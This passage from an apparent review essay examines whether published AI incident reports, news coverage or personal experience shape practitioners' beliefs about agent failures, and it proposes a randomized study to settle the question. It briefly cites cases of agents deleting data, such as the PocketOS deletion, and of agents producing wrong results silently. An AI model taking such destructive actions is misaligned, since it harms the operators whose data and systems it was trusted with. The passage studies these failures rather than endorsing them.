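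The session also seems to have affected students differently depending on their background. Five of the ten who had previously studied AI ethics chose accountability afterwards, compared with one of the other 20. These numbers are small, and the students had browsed different incidents, but the result fits the idea that people interpret incidents based on what they already know. An engineer who has run agents for two years would bring much more knowledge to an incident report than most students do.

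In their pre-class answers, most students said they had learned about promising uses of AI through courses and research, but about worrying ones mainly through social media and personal experience.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) studied people closer to deployment, who were building prototypes with language models. They tested a tool, also called Farsight, that takes a builder's instructions to the model, finds news stories about similar incidents in the AI Incident Database, and adds possible uses and harms generated by another model. They randomly assigned 42 prototype builders, 14 per group, to use either the full tool, a simpler version, or an existing written guide.

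Before using their tool, participants listed the harms that an email summariser might cause. Afterwards, they did the same for an article summariser. On average, the Farsight group named 2.4 more harms the second time, the group with the simpler version named 3.0 more, and the group with the written guide named 0.1 fewer.

This is good evidence that a tool can help people think of more harms, but weak evidence about incident reports, because Farsight shows them together with the model's suggestions and the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also found no change in how likely or severe the listed harms were. But the people who rated the harms barely agreed (kappa 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so the study could easily have missed a real change.

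In an earlier part of the study, ten Google employees rated 15 ideas for the tool on a five-point scale. A list of the latest AI incidents scored lowest, at 2.4. Incidents related to the user's own project scored 3.3, and model-generated examples of how people might use the product scored 4.1. Builders may pay more attention to cases that resemble their own work than to the latest news.

Persuasion can also shift people's estimates of risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who already knew more about the subject tended to change their estimates less. If the same holds for agents, experienced practitioners would react less to a dramatic story than newcomers do. But this audience chose to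 attend a talk about extreme risks, which is very different from an engineer reading a postmortem.

Studies of news coverage add little to our understanding of where practitioners get their picture of agent failures. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises earlier research in which the public's view of AI varied with exposure to science news. People who read science news differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that the news changed their views. The paper also cites one study in which the news played down AI's risks and another in which it presented AI as something to fear, so it isn't obvious whether the news would make practitioners more or less worried about AI, even if they believed everything they read.

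Two other papers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), examine what the news covers, not what its readers believe. The first notes that people who assess AI risks make little use of news sources. This is weak evidence that headlines don't drive formal risk assessments, though headlines could still influence an engineer's informal judgement.

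### Learning from experience and colleagues

Practitioners may instead learn mainly from their own systems, colleagues and vendors. If so, public cases would matter little, or would serve as useful warnings without changing which failures practitioners think are common.

The best evidence for this account is about software in general. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 564 Microsoft developers and found that they based their beliefs mainly on personal experience and much less on published research. The sample is large, but the developers all worked for one company, the survey took place long before today's agents existed, and research papers attract less attention than news of a deleted database.

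Practitioners who ignore the headlines and rely on personal experience can still be wrong about their own agents. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) found that some common beliefs about software defects did not match data from 46 projects.

Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From Software Failures*, interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, where a software fault can endanger a mission. None of the ten described a formal process for learning from failures. They discussed failures at coffee breaks and in short daily meetings, and all of them named the same senior colleague as the person to ask. One engineer said they had to hope that somebody in the team remembered an earlier case. In five more interviews, engineers in industries such as defence and healthcare described similar practices.

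The centre had written records, including a wiki with a page for lessons learned, but few engineers used them. The senior colleague mentioned a questionnaire for reviewing failures but admitted that people didn't use it. All ten said the same kinds of failure kept happening.

If engineers seldom look up their own organisation's failures, they may be even less likely to search a public database for other people's. But the interviewers asked mainly about failures within the organisation, so their study can't rule out that outside cases have an influence. Two of the ten interviewees co-authored the study, although they took no part in the initial analysis.

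Even a careful postmortem may change little. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) examined 13 public incident reports from companies such as Cloudflare, GitHub and Slack. The reports listed 50 lessons, 29 of them with at least one planned action. Some of the other 21 may have led to plans recorded elsewhere. The reports don't show how many of the planned actions the companies completed. Readers at other companies have less reason to act, since the failure didn't happen to them.

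Pan and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence specific to agents. Five of the 20 teams had built their own test sets, and four of those five had used material such as existing test cases, logs and support tickets. These teams use their own experience when they test an agent, but the interviews don't show whether an outside incident first persuaded them that they needed the tests.

None of these studies measures how much practitioners learn from vendors, so that part of the rival account is plausible but untested.

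### Intended use and actual use

The AI Incident Database's founders hoped that practitioners would consult it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives hypothetical examples. In one, a risk officer looks up a translation error and learns that no technical fix can fully prevent such errors, but that a company can reduce the risk by labelling the text as a machine translation. In another, a product manager adds a safety requirement after finding a similar case. The paper has no data on how many people have used the database in these ways.

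In early 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety. 80% said they would apply the researchers' methods for monitoring incidents, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. The interest may be real, but it is easy to express, especially to the people who designed the methods. Many interviewees also worked in government, research or civil society, where incident data can support a policy argument. They may never have to decide whether an agent can delete files.

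Richards and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which anyone had used incident data to learn something beyond the technical failure, and Feffer's classroom study is one of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that collecting incidents doesn't reduce risk unless somebody analyses them. It also cites work that found gaps between the risks developers expect and the harms in incident databases. These gaps suggest that developers' beliefs don't closely follow the databases.

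The evidence that published incidents distort practitioners' beliefs about agents is therefore weak. The evidence that software engineers rely on experience and colleagues is somewhat better, but it is mostly indirect and predates agents. Both accounts can be true, because a public case may matter most to an engineer with little experience, or when a failure is so rare that neither the engineer nor their colleagues have seen it.

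People can also change what they do about a failure without changing how likely they think it is. A shop owner who reads about PocketOS might restrict the agent's passwords while still thinking a deletion is very unlikely. That would be sensible, because the restriction takes little effort and a deletion would do serious damage. It would be a mistake only if the owner also neglected the wrong refunds that happen every week.

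### A study that could settle it

No published study seems to have measured what practitioners believe about agent failures before and after they read incident reports. To do this, researchers would first ask people who run agents to estimate how many of their next 10,000 runs will delete data, act on the wrong target, produce a wrong result without raising an error, or stop because of an outage. They would also ask them to divide 40 hours of engineering time among safeguards against these failures.

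The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. One would read real accounts of deletions, another equally long accounts of routine failures, and the third something unrelated. Everyone would answer the questions again that day and three months later. With permission, the researchers would also check whether participants had changed their agents' access, backups or tests.

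| Account | Estimated rate of deletions, compared with the third group | Safeguards, compared with the third group |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases distort beliefs | Rises beyond the true rate | More work on deletions, less on commoner failures |
| Published cases are useful warnings | Stays the same or moves closer to the true rate | Better protection against deletions, with little lost elsewhere |
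| Experience matters far more | Hardly changes | Hardly change |

The true rate is the hardest part to obtain. If agents delete data once in 100,000 runs, a participant with 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletions. Five hundred such participants would see about 50 in total, so the researchers would have to combine everyone's records. They would also have to check a sample for failures that nobody had noticed.

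The study would also need about 525 people, 175 in each of three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference (0.3 standard deviations) between two of the groups. Pan and colleagues received only 306 responses, and this study's participants would also have to come back three months later.

A cheaper study could search public code for changes to agents' permissions and to backups before and after 25 April 2026, when Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion. It would need a comparison with unrelated changes to the same projects, because developers may have been tightening permissions anyway. It would not show what developers believed, and it would miss companies that keep their code private.
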